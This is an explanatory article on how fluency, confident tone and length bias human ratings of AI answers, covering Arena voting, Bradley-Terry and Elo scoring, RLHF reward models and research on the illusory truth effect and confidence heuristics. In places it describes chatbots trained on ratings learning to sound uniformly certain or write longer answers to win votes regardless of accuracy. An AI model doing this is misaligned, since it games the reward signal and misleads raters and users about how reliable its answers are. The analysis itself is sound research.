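# How fluency, confidence and length sway human judgments of AI text

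## Ratings, reward models and surface cues

No simple test can grade the text that language models write, because a summary or a piece of advice can be good in some respects and bad in others. Developers and researchers therefore ask people to rate the text or vote on it. They use the results to rank models and to train new ones to produce more of what the raters liked. Both uses assume that people give the higher rating to the better text.

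The assumption is only partly true. Raters also reward correct grammar, a firm tone, neat layout and length, sometimes in text that is wrong. A *surface cue* is any feature of a text that a reader can notice without checking its content, mainly tone, polish, layout and length. A *cue bias* is the change in a rating that a surface cue causes when the content, especially its correctness, stays the same.

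### Raters and their tasks

Much of the research relies on crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks on an online platform, usually without special training. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used 377 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, all in the United States and each with more than 5,000 completed assignments and a success rate of at least 99%. Other projects hire a small group and keep working with the same people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, used 40 contractors hired on the basis of a screening test. The meaning of "expert" varies in this literature. Wu and Aji also employed 20 expert raters, who qualified by holding a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country. Such a degree is better evidence of their English than of their knowledge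 of the subject.

Unpaid ordinary users form by far the largest pool of raters. On Chatbot Arena, a website that Berkeley researchers opened in 2023, a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for one before the models' names appear. By January 2024, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, whom they expected to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. The site, now called Arena, has become a company that sells evaluations to AI developers. Its annualized revenue had reached 100 million dollars by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the total number of votes at more than 82 million. Nobody screens the voters, though Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes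 on anonymous models count towards the rankings.

Rating tasks also vary, and the simplest is to give a score. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers grade each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Scores are easy to collect but hard to compare between raters, because one person's 3 can mean the same as another's 4.

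Pairwise choice avoids the need for a shared grading standard, since the rater only has to say which of two answers is better. Chiang and colleagues chose it for Arena because they could not hold tens of thousands of strangers to one standard. But a choice doesn't show how good either answer is, so the winner may be poor. Arena's voters can press "tie" or "both are bad" when neither answer deserves the vote. Raters can also rank several answers, as the InstructGPT contractors did, and a ranking of four answers contains six pairwise choices.

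A third format is error marking. Hosking and colleagues gave the same texts to a second group of crowdworkers, who answered yes or no for each of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. This format has raters judge correctness separately. With a single score or choice, each rater decides how much a factual mistake should count against a pleasant tone, and the data don't record that decision.

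### From votes to ratings

A pile of pairwise votes does not yet rank anything. The obvious method would be to average each model's win rate, but *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of Arena's rankings, explains why that misleads: *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that a plain average ignores the strength of the opponents. Chess had the same problem, and the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised a solution that AI researchers later borrowed. If model A has the rating a and model B the rating b, then

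expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and A's expected score is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%.

After each contest, the ratings move towards the result. A's new rating is a + K × (result − expected score), where K sets the size of the change. With K at 32, the value Wu and Aji used, a model with a 100-point lead gains about 11.5 points for a win and loses about 20.5 for a defeat. Each change depends on the current ratings, so the order of the votes affects the final ratings. Wu and Aji recomputed their ratings 10,000 times with the votes in random order to reduce this effect.

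The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses the same curve and avoids the problem of order. It assigns each competitor one strength, s for A and t for B, and sets

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − t)))

A computer then finds the strengths that make all the votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, so adding the same number to every strength changes nothing. One unit of strength corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Chatbot Arena began with Elo ratings and switched to Bradley-Terry because, according to Chiang and colleagues, it is better for statistical estimation.

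Differences at the top of such a ranking can be very small. Mehr News Agency's *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, a Persian-language round-up, gives Arena's text scores for the third week of August 2026. Claude Fable 5 led with 1508, and OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.6 Sol, was eighteenth with 1482. On the Elo scale, that 26-point gap means the higher-scoring model is expected to win about 54% of votes, roughly four more in every hundred than an even split. Neither formula has a term for the reason behind a vote, so the ranking would be the same whether accuracy or tone won those four.

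### How ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that turned raw language models into usable chatbots, also uses the Bradley-Terry formula. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of the two answers and a label for the one the rater preferred. Developers use these pairs to train a reward model, typically a language model with a small added network that outputs one number for each answer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), training adjusts those numbers so that the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the gap between them, gives the raters' choices the highest possible probability. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards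 higher-scoring answers. In the InstructGPT project, people compared answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the last stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The raters' habits thus shape text that no rater sees. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the reward signal a proxy at best and lists length bias, a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies, among the unexpected problems RLHF can cause.

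### Telling a bias from a good reason

If longer answers win more votes, that doesn't prove voters are biased towards length, because the longer answer may cover an exception that the shorter one leaves out. Firm answers may also be correct more often than hesitant ones, in which case voters are right to favour firmness. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect, between their raters' scores for overall quality and for assertiveness, meaning how firmly a text presents its claims as fact. They left open whether firmness had raised the quality scores or good answers had struck people as firm.

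An experiment can settle whether a cue itself affects ratings by changing only that cue and comparing the ratings of the two versions. This is easier for some cues than for others. An editor can turn sentences into a bulleted list without changing any claims, but lengthening a text by a hundred words means adding content or repeating it. Changing a hedge, wording such as "probably" that signals doubt, also changes the content, because a hedge is itself a claim about the strength of the evidence. Much of the value of an experiment on cue bias depends on how well it separates the cue from the content.

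A small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula makes the distinction exact:

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + w × c)))

Here d is how much better A is than B in quality, c is how much more of the cue A has, and w is the weight raters give the cue after accounting for quality. The cue bias is w × c. If w is zero, the cue has no effect of its own, however strongly it correlates with quality in the data. Arena (formerly LMArena) fits a model of this general form, with style features as the cues, for the style-controlled versions of its rankings, as *Arena-Rank* describes.

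In an example with invented numbers, answer A is better than answer B by 0.5. Without surface cues, raters would prefer A about 62% of the time. But B is longer and sounds more confident, and these cues shift raters' judgments by 0.7 in its favor, so w × c is −0.7. The sum is −0.2, so raters prefer A, the better answer, only about 45% of the time.

Even ten thousand votes would only estimate the 45% more precisely, and the worse answer would still be ahead. A reward model that fitted these votes perfectly would score B above A by 0.2, and RLHF would then push the language model towards answers like B. Nobody can tell from the 45% alone which answer is better, because the same figure would result if B were slightly better and the cues had no effect. An experiment can separate the two explanations. If raters compare two versions with identical content, d is zero, and the version with the favoured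 cues should win about 67% of the time. The analyst can calculate the 0.7 from that result.

The same bias would matter much less if the answers were further apart in quality. If A were better by 2 instead of 0.5, the bias would cut its share of the votes from 88% to 79%, and most raters would still choose the stronger answer. Cue bias distorts results most when models are nearly equal, as the leading ones now are. The 26 points between first and eighteenth place on Arena's text ranking come to about 0.15 on the scale of the toy case, so a cue advantage a quarter the size of B's would outweigh them if it consistently favoured one model. The formula is a simplification because it gives every rater the same w for every prompt. A reader looking for a recipe surely weighs length differently from one who wants a one-line answer.

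### Why raters lean on cues

Noticing that a text sounds confident takes no effort, but checking whether it is right can take minutes. To check the quality of Arena's votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley judge 160 comparisons, using a search engine to verify the answers. Each comparison took three to five minutes. At four minutes each, the 240,000 votes that the site had collected by then would have taken 16,000 hours, and the voters were unpaid. Crowdworkers paid by the task have even less reason to open a search engine. Wu and Aji made their crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, to ensure that they read the answers.

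The Berkeley check also shows that fast voting leads to mistakes. Arena's voters agreed with the individual fact-checkers in 73% to 83% of the comparisons, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other in 79% for one pair of models and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They regarded the result as a sign of decent quality, which was reasonable for the models they used, because GPT-4-Turbo was facing clearly weaker opponents and its advantage was often obvious. The figures are limited evidence of how well voters judge models that are nearly equal, where a missed error is more likely to decide the vote.

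Facts are also what raters disagree about most. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means all raters agree, and found 0.94 for whether a text refused to answer and 0.64 for whether it contained a factual error. Anyone can see a refusal, but a rater will notice a wrong date only if they know the right one or look it up.

Asking raters about accuracy separately does not fully solve this, because of the halo effect, in which an overall impression colours the judgment of separate qualities. A teacher who likes a pupil's handwriting, for example, may also find the argument sounder. Hosking and colleagues did not use the term, but one of their attention checks produced something that looks very much like it. They showed raters two texts from the same model, one of which answered a different prompt. Raters rightly marked this text down for relevance, but they also reported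 more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression and then judge each kind of error in its light. Some raters may simply have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong for this question", but that would hardly explain the contradictions. The bad impression here came from a fault of content. If polish creates a good impression that works the same way, it can lower the number of errors raters report without their consciously giving credit for style.

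How far a rater should trust a confident tone depends on the speaker's *calibration*, the match between the confidence a speaker expresses and how often the speaker is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it rains on about seventy of them. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions with "certainly" and gets 95 right, and answers another 100 with "probably" and gets 70 right. A rater who favours its firm answers will pick correct ones more often without checking anything. Now suppose the chatbot knows just as much but writes "certainly" all 200 times. It is still right 165 times, but its tone no longer helps the rater find the 35 mistakes. If the rater keeps rewarding firmness out of habit, training on those ratings favours the chatbot that always says "certainly" over the one that sometimes says "probably".

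## Why text that is easy to read feels true

Ease of reading can mislead a rater, just as a uniformly confident tone can. Psychologists use the term *processing fluency* for how easy a text feels to read. *Textual fluency* is how grammatical and natural the text itself is, regardless of its content. Textual fluency usually makes reading easier, but a grammatical insurance policy can be hard to read, and a misspelled note from a friend can be easy.

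### From ease to truth

Suppose a reader who knows nothing about Osorno sees the sentence "Osorno is in Chile." She reads it easily, perhaps because she saw it last week or because the print is sharp. She notices the ease but not its cause. When someone asks whether the sentence is true, she has no relevant knowledge to draw on, so she takes the ease as a hint. The sentence feels familiar, and familiar statements are mostly right, so she mistakes an effect of the print or the earlier reading for a sign that the sentence is true.

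Text and speech can be easy to process for many reasons that have nothing to do with whether they are true. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists the contrast between print and background, legible handwriting, the typeface, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

Treating ease as a sign of truth is often sensible. The first moon landing has one correct year and many wrong ones, so most readers have seen it dated to 1969 far more often than to 1967, and the date that comes to mind easily is usually right. The habit misleads when a claim is easy to read or recall for reasons unrelated to its truth.

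Reading times support the first step of this account. In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, participants read repeated items faster than new ones. They also leaned towards answering "true" for repeated items, beyond any gain in speed.

### Repetition, colour and rhyme

The research began with studies of repetition. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. Few students would have known whether the statements were true. One false statement, cited in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, was that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Some statements appeared in every session and the rest appeared once. Ratings for the repeated statements rose from session to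 session, whether the statements were true or false, while ratings for the others stayed the same. Psychologists now call this the *illusory truth effect*, the tendency to judge a statement truer because one has met it before.

Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but it also leaves a memory of the statement, so repetition cannot test the effect of ease alone. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, varied only how easy statements were to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in blue or red, which are easy to read against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Students judged the easier-to-read statements true more often. Colour has no bearing on geography and gives readers no earlier encounter to remember, so this result is more direct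 evidence than repetition can provide that ease itself makes statements seem true.

Rhyme is closer to the polish a writer can add. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, asked people how accurately unfamiliar aphorisms described human behaviour. They paired each rhyming aphorism with a version that had the same meaning but didn't rhyme. For example, "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" became "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, there were 30 such pairs, made mostly by replacing the last word with a synonym. Readers rated the rhyming originals as more accurate.

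It mattered that the sayings were unfamiliar, because people may assume that a saying became famous for good reason. In an earlier article, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) reported that American students judged a well-known proverb about opposites attracting to be more accurate than a new sentence making the same claim. Using unfamiliar rhymes removes most of that objection, but a rhyme still makes a sentence sound like a proverb, and some readers may have trusted it as they would a proverb. The colour experiment avoids this problem.

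### How strong the effects are

*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, measured how much repetition makes statements seem truer. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings spread) when researchers compared people's first and second ratings of the same statement, and 0.53 when they compared repeated statements with new ones in the same session.

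Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, drew on much more evidence, with 182 studies from 1977 to 2025 and 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96% of published studies reported a significant effect, which is more than an unbiased record would normally show. Small studies did report larger effects than big ones. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated an effect size of 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would then get a higher rating than a comparable new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

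The effect is real but modest. It appears in people aged 5 to 80, in laboratories and online, and even when researchers pay participants for accurate answers. It also varies a good deal with the material, with an effect size of 0.41 for plain trivia-style statements and only 0.17 for news headlines. Ye and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller for headlines because researchers had not chosen them to be ambiguous, and because the look of a social media post may put readers on their guard.

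Making text easier to see has a much smaller effect than repeating it. The effect of colour in Reber and Schwarz's experiment was only 0.13, which by the same calculation means that the easier statement seems truer about 54% of the time. If repetition works entirely by making text easier to read, this difference needs an explanation. Perhaps repetition makes a sentence much easier to read than a change of colour does.

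The rival explanation, *referential theory*, is that people judge a statement true when what they remember about its parts fits together. A statement links several things, such as a city and a country, and each encounter strengthens those links in the reader's memory. Repetition would then make a claim more credible by strengthening the links, and the feeling of ease would be a by-product. The theory has trouble explaining the effect of colour, which strengthens no links. *Truth by Repetition … without repetition* found that merely telling people a statement had been repeated affected how true they thought it. The ease account has trouble explaining this, because being told so does not make a sentence easier to read. Both explanations can be right, and the size of the effects suggests that repetition works through more than ease.

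### Why knowing better is weak protection

For decades researchers assumed that repetition made a statement more believable only when readers couldn't judge whether it was true. Fazio and colleagues (2015) tested this by including statements on subjects their participants knew about, such as the claim that Scots call their pleated skirt a sari. Repetition raised belief in these as well, so participants apparently did not always use what they knew.

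To explain this, Fazio and colleagues compared two models of what a person does on reading a statement. Let F be the probability that the person relies on ease and answers "true", K the probability that they retrieve the relevant knowledge, and G the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. If ease comes first, the chance of calling a false statement true is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

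If knowledge comes first, the chance is

(1 − K) × (F + (1 − F) × G)

The models can predict very different effects of repetition. Suppose, as an invented example, that people can recognise a falsehood 90% of the time, so K is 0.9, that G is 0.5, and that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. In the model with ease first, the share of people who accept the falsehood rises from 14.5% to 24%. In the model with knowledge first, it rises from 5.5% to 6%. Fazio and colleagues found that the model with ease first fitted their data better.

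*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) weakens that conclusion. It points out that the knowledge-first model Fazio and colleagues used had more unknowns than the data could determine, and it presents a corrected version that also accounts for people finding it harder to refute a falsehood than to confirm a truth. With this correction, the two models did about equally well on seven existing data sets.

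A new experiment with 198 online participants compared the two models. Participants first rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged whether those statements and 60 new ones were true or false. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on glaring ones, and only the knowledge-first model fitted these results. A second experiment gave 126 students a hint before each statement. For example, before a claim about which aircraft has no engine, students read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Relevant hints made the students far better at telling true statements from false ones but did not shrink the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, but its fit was poor.

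Knowledge evidently helps more than Fazio and colleagues thought, but repetition changed judgments even of statements that most people could tell were false. A rater who knows the subject will reject most absurd claims, but that knowledge protects less well against plausible errors, which raters most need to catch.

### Needlessly long words

Long words make a text harder to read, and they can make its author seem less intelligent, though many writers use them to sound clever. In three experiments reported in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer (2006) varied the complexity of a text's wording and asked readers how intelligent the author was. Readers judged the author less intelligent when the wording was more complex, whether the original text was good or bad, and their difficulty in processing the text accounted for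 the drop. In a fourth experiment, a hard-to-read typeface also made the author seem less intelligent, with the wording unchanged.

Sophisticated wording may still impress readers. Oppenheimer tested needlessly long words, but a doctor who writes "myocardial infarction" in a case report is being exact, and a reader may rightly take the term as a sign of training. Long words can slow readers down while also suggesting expertise. Oppenheimer measured the net effect with university students reading essays and similar texts. In other settings, the suggestion of expertise may outweigh the slower reading. Hosking and colleagues tested complex wording in chatbot answers directly.

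### When readers discount the ease

On this account, ease misleads readers because they don't know where it comes from, so readers who see the cause should stop treating the feeling as evidence. Psychologists call this *discounting*. Oppenheimer's fifth experiment used a text that was hard to read for an obvious reason, a printer low on toner. Readers overcorrected for the difficulty and judged the author of the faint text to be more intelligent.

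McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found that people judged rhyming aphorisms to be more accurate than non-rhyming versions. This advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate an aphorism's poetic form from its meaning.

General warnings have worked less well. In the studies that Ye and colleagues pooled, telling participants that some statements might be false made no reliable difference to the effect, which was 0.34 with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 without one. The contrast with rhyme makes sense, since readers cautioned about rhyme are told where the feeling of truth comes from, while readers warned about falsehoods have to work that out themselves.

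Asking people to judge whether a statement was true when they first saw it worked much better. The later effect of repetition was then 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.42 when people first rated something irrelevant, such as how interesting the statement was. Judging truth early may prompt people to recall what they know, which then competes with the feeling of ease. Some of the underlying studies suggest that this protection wears off after about two days.

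Specific information about a statement had an even stronger effect. When researchers marked statements as false at the first encounter, through corrections, unreliable sources or phrases such as "it is unlikely that", people on average believed the repeated statements less than new ones. Labels alone had little effect, but only five results measured them.

### From trivia to chatbot answers

These 182 studies used trivia, general knowledge, headlines, conspiracy theories, political claims, advertisements and meaningless sentences, but no chatbot answers. A typical participant judged a single sentence that researchers had picked because hardly anyone would know whether it was true, whereas a person rating a chatbot reads several paragraphs, often in reply to their own question. Applying the result to chatbot answers is therefore an inference, and some parts of it are safer than others.

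Ease of reading probably affects what people prefer as well as what they believe. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, note that people like things better when they feel easy to perceive. A voter comparing AI answers could therefore favour the one that reads more smoothly without ever asking whether it is true.

Pairwise voting may also encourage this effect. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes one view that ease of reading influences people most when it is unexpected, as when a clear statement follows several that were hard to read. Showing two answers side by side makes such a contrast easy to notice. The contrast would usually have to come from wording and layout, since a voting site normally displays both answers in the same colour and typeface.

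Repetition could also make claims in AI text feel true, though this is less obvious. A rater may read the same claim in both answers, or in the opening and summary of one long answer. Rewording the claim probably wouldn't weaken the effect, because Ye and colleagues found it was just as strong when a statement was reworded. If two models share a popular misconception, each answer could make the other more convincing. That would not favour either model in the vote, but it would make the error harder to spot. No experiment described here has tested this, and raters who judge accuracy as they read might be largely unaffected.

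Readers could also learn to distrust smooth prose. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants came to associate ease with falsehood, and the illusory truth effect then reversed. People who have often found mistakes in a chatbot's polished answers may have learned a similar distrust, but readers who haven't checked the answers won't have.

People are more likely to judge a statement true when its colour makes it easy to read, and the effect is about as large as the gap between first and eighteenth place on Arena's text ranking. Whether ease of reading has as large an effect in a four-paragraph answer is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from translation, where a sentence can read perfectly and still misstate its source.

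## Why confident advisers are believed

A speaker's confidence is often a clue to whether a statement is true, because most people sound surer about their own street than about a foreign city. A listener who follows the surer of two speakers will therefore often do well. Psychologists use the term *confidence heuristic* for the habit of taking a speaker's expressed confidence as a sign of knowledge or accuracy. It is a rule of thumb that saves the effort of a full comparison.

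### When the rule pays

Thomas and McFadyen (1995) introduced, as pure theory, the idea that people treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, illustrate it with two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between two restaurants. Ava has heard from her sister that one is much better, and Ben knows nothing about either. Both want the better meal and want to eat together. Ava will probably state her preference more firmly, so it makes sense for Ben to go along with it even if she never mentions her sister.

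The theory assumes that speakers sound confident in proportion to the strength of their information, and that confident statements persuade listeners more. Thomas and McFadyen proved that people who behave this way and want the same outcome will reach the best joint choice. Behaving this way is most useful when people can't easily pass on the information itself, as when someone recognises a face but can't explain how.

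Suppose Ava and Ben choose between two new restaurants every week. Each week one of them, chosen at random, has a tip that is right 90% of the time, and the other can only guess. If each sounds sure only when they have the tip, they can follow whoever sounds surer and pick the better restaurant 90% of the time. Now suppose Ben starts to sound certain every week and Ava always defers to him. They still choose well 90% of the time when he has the tip, but only 50% of the time when he is guessing. That averages 70%, the same as if they tossed a coin to decide whom to follow.

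Ben has little reason to bluff, since he eats the same bad meals. A used-car dealer, the counterexample Pulford and colleagues give, gains when the customer believes him, whether or not the car lasts, and he loses nothing by sounding certain. Economists call such claims *cheap talk*, and a sensible customer gives them less weight.

Training on human ratings rewards a chatbot for a firm tone that wins votes, whether or not the answer is right. This puts it closer to the position of a dealer than to that of an adviser who shares the listener's goals. The rater may still take the answer as advice from someone who knows more and wants the same thing.

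### Two stock pickers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested whether people prefer an adviser who is more confident than the facts justify. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated. The other predicted the same direction for every stock but with more confidence, giving an 80% chance of a rise where the first gave 65%. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the advisers had the direction right in 18 of 24 forecasts.

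In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. His confidence made them think he knew more. In the third experiment, they also thought he had made more correct calls, although both advisers had picked the same direction every time. That experiment suggested that students who enjoy thinking hard were, if anything, more drawn to him.

The students' preference may be less foolish than it looks. Whenever both advisers had the direction right, the overconfident one was closer to what happened, so a student who judged forecast by forecast would put him ahead by 18 to 6. But when he was wrong, he missed by more. Suppose, to simplify, that the calibrated adviser had said 75% every time and the other 90%. A common measure of forecasting error is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with a rise counted as 1 and a fall as 0. The calibrated adviser's error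 would be 0.1875 and the overconfident one's 0.21. That is a narrow advantage, it appears only on a measure that penalises large misses heavily, and few students would work it out in their heads.

### Pairs who had to agree

Pulford and colleagues tested, with real pairs, whether people who know more are more confident and therefore more persuasive. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in twos to pick a culprit from nine photographs. Each student held a computer-made likeness of the kind British police use, and could describe it to the partner but not show it. In 16 of the 23 rounds, one student's likeness closely resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none. Each student earned 40 pence if both chose the right face, 20 pence if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

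Students with the good likeness reported more confidence than those with the poor one, 70 out of 100 against 57. The pair settled on the face the good likeness pointed to in 61% of those rounds, agreed on another face in 32% and disagreed in the rest. In a pilot study, students working alone with only the poor likeness picked the right face 7% of the time.

The second experiment gave 82 students an easier task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. Pairs settled on the better-informed student's answer in 86% of rounds. Pulford and colleagues read this as a much larger effect, but a partner who guesses between two shapes will be right half the time. Based on the pilot results, two students who never spoke would both have chosen the right answer in about 48% of rounds with shapes and about 5% with faces. The 86% therefore overstates how much persuasion took place.

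A third experiment put half the pairs in separate rooms to communicate only by instant message. Better-informed students prevailed in 85% of rounds overall, and the researchers found no reliable difference between typing and talking. Confidence can evidently persuade without a voice or a face, which makes the result more relevant to chatbots. Speed was a strong cue. The better-informed student proposed an answer first in 73% of rounds, and students who often went first also persuaded their partners more often, even when their evidence was weak.

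These experiments varied the students' evidence but didn't control how confidently they spoke. Better-informed students could also describe telling details or answer sooner, so the results don't isolate the effect of confident wording. They do show that the rule works well among people who share a goal and have no reason to bluff. It may fail when some people are more dominant than others, since in the third experiment, students with more dominant personalities were more persuasive when they had weak evidence.

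### When listeners learn of the error

Confidence can backfire once a listener discovers a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In one of their experiments, described in The Psychologist, a confident witness and an uncertain one gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. People at first found the confident witness more credible, but they found the uncertain one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about something else that day.

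A follow-up by Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) offers an explanation. People presume that a speaker is calibrated until they have evidence of the speaker's accuracy, and then judge the speaker by how well confidence and accuracy matched. Young children don't seem to make this comparison. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged 5 and 6 used both confidence and accuracy to judge who was credible, but only adults found people less credible when their confidence didn't match their accuracy.

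Sah and colleagues ran experiments in which they controlled who found out about an adviser's errors. Participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. Money was at stake, as better guesses earned more lottery tickets. The fictional adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right or wrong five times in a row. In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. They rated confident advisers as more credible than less confident ones when the advisers had been right (4.00 against 3.67), but less credible when the advisers had been wrong (2.23 against 2.84).

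A second study, with 377 participants, varied the feedback. When participants learned after every photograph whether the adviser had been right, confident advisers who were wrong again got the lowest ratings. Another group learned nothing, and could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. This group rated the confident advisers as more credible, 3.54 against 3.20, and also followed them more closely. Sah and colleagues measured influence as

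persuasiveness = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

so a person who starts at 150 pounds, receives the advice "170" and ends at 164 scores 0.7. Confident advisers averaged 0.93 and unsure ones 0.60, and it made no difference whether they were right.

A third group could buy feedback on the next photograph for one lottery ticket, when a perfect guess earned two. They bought it about 22% of the time. Among participants with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure adviser. Confidence therefore made people more likely to accept the advice and less likely to check it. Participants who never bought feedback moved much further towards confident advisers than towards unsure ones, while those who bought it showed no such difference. People chose whether to buy, so this comparison may partly reflect the kind of person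 who checks.

Price and Stone's students also received feedback but still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest that those students may have paid less attention because they had no guesses of their own to make and, it seems, no money to win. The advisers were also only 15 percentage points apart, against about 65 in the weight-guessing studies. Feedback evidently doesn't help much unless it makes the mismatch obvious.

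### An unsure adviser and uncertain advice

An adviser can say "There is a 57% chance" with complete confidence, because it describes the uncertainty of the event rather than the adviser's own doubt, as "I'm not sure" does. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) studied these two kinds of uncertainty separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Many of the tasks involved predicting the result of a game that day. Some advisers simply said that the Chicago Cubs would win, and others first said they were not sure. Others gave the Cubs a 57% chance, said they were more likely to win or, for other questions, gave a range of scores.

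Participants thought less of advisers who said they were not sure, but not of those who gave a probability or a range. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. However, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes that people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". This is awkward for people who write or train chatbots, because "probably" is a much more natural hedge than "57%".

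Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested numerical forecasts that came with a confidence interval, a range meant to show how far off the estimate might be. In all but one of their studies, participants chose the adviser's forecast over their own more often when it included the interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

People know that the outcome of a baseball game is uncertain, so an adviser who gives odds can seem well informed. An adviser who gives a 57% chance that Canberra is the capital of Australia seems uninformed, because the answer can be looked up. Rude (2023), in slides for a talk on forecasting, asks whether this difference between uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from missing knowledge could reconcile the conflicting findings on confidence. Many questions that people ask chatbots have known answers, so the baseball results may be a poor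 guide to them.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,122 people read a short text containing a statistic, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement.

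Across their four online experiments, the verbal statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and the range lowered it by 0.15. The verbal statement also lowered trust in the people who produced the number by 0.21, while the range had almost no effect on it. A field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website found that a range did not significantly lower trust. In the online tests, the word "estimated" on its own did not lower trust, but readers did not notice any uncertainty in it, so it did not work as a warning.

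One explanation is that a numerical range limits the doubt. It puts the possible error at about 5% either way, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves readers to guess its size. This can't fully explain the difference, because doubling the range, or changing the words to "a lot higher or lower", did not make the number seem significantly more uncertain. Readers may also assume that someone who gives a range has measured the uncertainty. Either way, a careful speaker who expresses doubt in words, as chatbots mostly do, is likely to lose more trust than one who expresses it in numbers.

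### What a rater finds out

Like the participants who received no feedback, people who rate AI answers are usually not told when an answer contains an error, such as a wrong date. Sah and colleagues did not study such raters, so applying their result here is an inference.

Arena's anonymous voting makes it even harder for a model to lose credibility through confident mistakes, because a voter who later discovers that a confident answer was false won't know when they are judging that model again. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that advisers who make several predictions can seem more expert if they lower their average confidence and vary it more. A voter who reads only one answer from each model can't see whether a model's confidence varies with its knowledge.

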